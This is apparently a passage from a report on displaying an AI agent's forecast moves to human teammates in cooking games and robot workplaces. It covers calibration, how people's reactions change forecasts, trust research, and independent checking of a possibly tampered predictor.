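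A player can learn little about roles even from a named subtask, because a role such as "I fill the pots and you serve" lasts for many subtasks. One player in Fernandes and Sardinha's study felt that the agent cooperated but that they could not coordinate with it, and wanted to divide up the tasks. A display could show what the agent has been doing, for instance that it fetched eight of the last nine onions. This would not forecast what the agent will do next, but a player could use it to decide which job to take.

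### Showing uncertainty

The predictor for Overcooked computes a probability for every action, so the game could show how confident each forecast is. But the arrows already vary in size and transparency to show the order of the moves, so a player might not know whether a faint arrow means "later" or "less likely". Confidence would need a different signal, such as a dashed outline.

The probabilities would also have to be calibrated, so that forecasts given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Calibrating them on games between AI agents would not be enough. In the Matrix kitchen, the predictor's accuracy for the SP agent was 76% with AI partners but 60% with people. Probabilities that matched its accuracy with AI partners would therefore have been about 16 percentage points too high, on average, with people.

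A display can also hide weak forecasts. Suppose a correct forecast saves the player *b* seconds compared with having no forecast, and a wrong one costs *c* seconds. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, showing it is worth

*p* · *b* − (1 − *p*) · *c*

which is positive when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If an arrow saves half a second when right and costs half a second when wrong, the game should show it whenever *p* is above 50%. If a wrong subtask costs four seconds and a correct one saves only one, *p* has to be above 80%.

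This rule would often leave the screen blank at a fork, where the player most needs help. A blank screen could also look like a forecast that the agent will wait. When the agent has two plausible routes, drawing both, with the likelier one thicker, would probably be better, because the player would know not to enter either too soon. The current predictor cannot supply whole routes, because it predicts each step separately. A model that chose one action at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, could generate a hundred possible continuations. The game could then group them by route and show the two most common.

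Some evidence suggests that people make good use of expressed uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI's moves in a shared task of placing pieces on a board. They accepted 78.3% of its wrong moves when its wording was generic and 36.4% when the wording was hedged. When the AI hedged its own statements, which is the version developers could deploy, people accepted 50.2%. The hedging also lowered people's ratings of how likely the moves were to be correct, from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from general suspicion, which would also lead people to reject good moves. Overcooked players also don't have enough time to read a hedged sentence.

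A designer could instead tell players how reliable the predictor is before the game starts, when doing so would take no attention away from play. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The Influence of Agent Reliability on Trust in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested 60 teams, each with one human operator and two software agents that helped to detect battlefield threats. Knowing how reliable the agents were significantly affected team performance and how far operators corrected bad recommendations. An Overcooked player might benefit from knowing that the arrows are right about four times out of five with the FCP agent, and less often with the SP agent.

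### When the human reacts to the forecast

The predictor learned from games in which the target agent's partners never saw the forecasts. Seeing them can change what a human does, and that can change what the agent does.

Suppose the lower route takes the robot six steps and the upper route takes eight. The robot takes the lower route if it is empty and the upper route if someone is standing in the lower one. In the recordings, partners who stood in the lower passage stayed there 90% of the time, so the predictor forecasts the upper route and is right 90% of the time. Now a human in the lower passage sees arrows pointing to the upper route, realises they are forcing the robot to take a detour, and steps out of the way. The robot then takes the lower route, and the forecast is wrong. If half the people who see the arrows do this, the forecast's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, although neither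 the robot nor the predictor has changed.

Which forecast is right now depends on how the human responds to it:

| How the human responds | If the display shows "upper" | If the display shows "lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the arrows and stays | Robot goes up: right | Robot goes up: wrong |
| Steps out in either case | Robot goes down: wrong | Robot goes down: right |
| Steps out to spare the robot a detour, but stays when the arrows point at them | Robot goes down: wrong | Robot goes up: wrong |

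For the person who always steps out, the correct forecast is "lower", even though that forecast was right only 10% of the time in the recordings. For the person in the last row, no single route can be right, so the display should show both routes or neither.

Feedback can also make a forecast come true. Suppose the human and the robot are about to swap places, and the robot will take whichever route the human leaves free. If the display shows "upper", the human takes the lower route and the robot takes the upper one. Had the display shown "lower", the robot might just as easily have taken the lower route. The forecast works rather like a traffic light, and it helps even if the predictor has no information about the robot. The predictor's measured accuracy would then overstate how well it predicts the robot.

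Feedback is probably weak with the current display, because people can barely respond within 0.6 seconds, but it would matter more with a longer horizon. Even now, it may be another reason accuracy generally fell when the agents played with people. Wang and colleagues could test this with their existing games by running the predictor on those in which people saw no forecasts and comparing its accuracy with that in games where people saw them.

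To correct the problem, developers would need recordings of people playing with the display on. The predictor should receive the displayed forecast as an input, along with the state of the game. At random times, the display should also stay blank or show the second most likely route. Otherwise, the predictor would have little chance to learn how the same person in the same position reacts to different arrows. Some of these forecasts would be deliberately poor, so it would make sense to start with low-stakes games. Retraining would change the forecasts, and people might respond differently to the new ones, so developers would have to repeat the process until accuracy stopped changing much.

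### Predictable errors and trust

*Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people trust an agent more when its errors are consistent. Thirty people played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed the gun, while the player fired and could take over the aiming at any time. Some agents always missed in the same direction, for instance above and to the right, while others missed in random directions. Each kind had a good version, set to hit about 70% of the missiles when playing alone, and a poor version, set to hit about 30%.

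| Agent | Missiles the team destroyed | Time the player spent aiming, per 90-second round | Trust (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, consistent errors | 82% | 5.3 s | 7.82 |
| Good, random errors | 72% | 10.6 s | 6.28 |
| Poor, consistent errors | 60% | 24.2 s | 2.16 |
| Poor, random errors | 58% | 27.7 s | 2.17 |
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 s | Not applicable |

Consistent errors led to significantly higher trust in the good agents (p = 0.0011) and better scores, presumably because players learned to correct for the errors. Consistency made no difference to trust in the poor agents, but their ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so there was little room for a difference.

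By analogy, a predictor that always shows a turn one step too early may be easier to use than one that makes the same number of errors at random. But Daronnat and colleagues changed the agent's own behaviour, so their result does not show that adding a forecast to an unpredictable agent would make people trust it more.

Trust also depends on the order and balance of good and bad experiences. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) summarises earlier findings that trust builds on its previous level, that failures usually affect it more than successes, and that it settles down with repetition. The paper models trust with a Beta distribution, whose average is

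trust = α / (α + β)

where α reflects the successes so far and β the failures. For illustration, suppose each correct forecast adds 1 to α and each wrong one adds 3 to β. If 80% of the forecasts are right, trust settles at about 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) ≈ 57%, so people trust the display less than its accuracy deserves. If the display hides its weakest forecasts and 95% of the rest are right, trust settles at about 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 3) ≈ 86%.

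Accurate information can also lead people to rely too much on a weak teammate. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) reports a follow-up to the Overcooked experiment with the planning agent. This time, 68 players could pass ingredients to the agent. Those who saw its intentions used a larger share of their actions to pass it things (p = 0.003) and trusted it more (p = 0.047), but their teams scored significantly lower. Berberian and colleagues think the agent's poor performance is the likely reason that showing its intentions did not help.

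The displayed intentions were the agent's actual intentions, so a better predictor would not have solved this problem. Players may have assumed that a teammate that was clear about what it was doing was also good at it. A display could counter this by also showing results, such as how many soups each player had delivered.

### Who should check the predictor

Wang and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a predictor to mislead people, which might cause a serious failure. They also suggest that a third party could supply the predictor. A company could then test its robot thoroughly and still put its workers at risk by installing someone else's faulty or malicious display.

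Average accuracy would be a poor safeguard. If an attacker changed one forecast in a hundred, a predictor that is normally right 80% of the time would still be right at least 79% of the time. The attacker could choose the moments when a person was about to step into the robot's path, and the person would be inclined to believe the arrows because they had usually been right. Even without an attacker, a predictor can become dangerous if the developer retrains the robot and nobody updates the predictor.

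Forecasts are easy to check afterwards, because less than a second after the arrows appear, the agent has either made those moves or not. The organisation that uses the robot seems best placed to record the results, because it has the data from actual use and is responsible for the people who work there. The supplier would be judging its own product, and the robot's developer might prefer a display that makes the robot look predictable. An independent tester could test the predictor before anyone relies on it, especially at forks and in tight spaces, and repeat the tests after every update to the robot or the predictor.

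Adding a second predictor as a check might create false confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. Overall, the AIs misled teams in 1.7% of cases where the team's own first answer had been correct. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose to more than 10%. Two predictors trained on the same recordings would probably share many errors, and tampering with those recordings could corrupt both. Where a collision could injure someone, the robot should have a sensor that stops it when a person is too close, whatever the arrows show.
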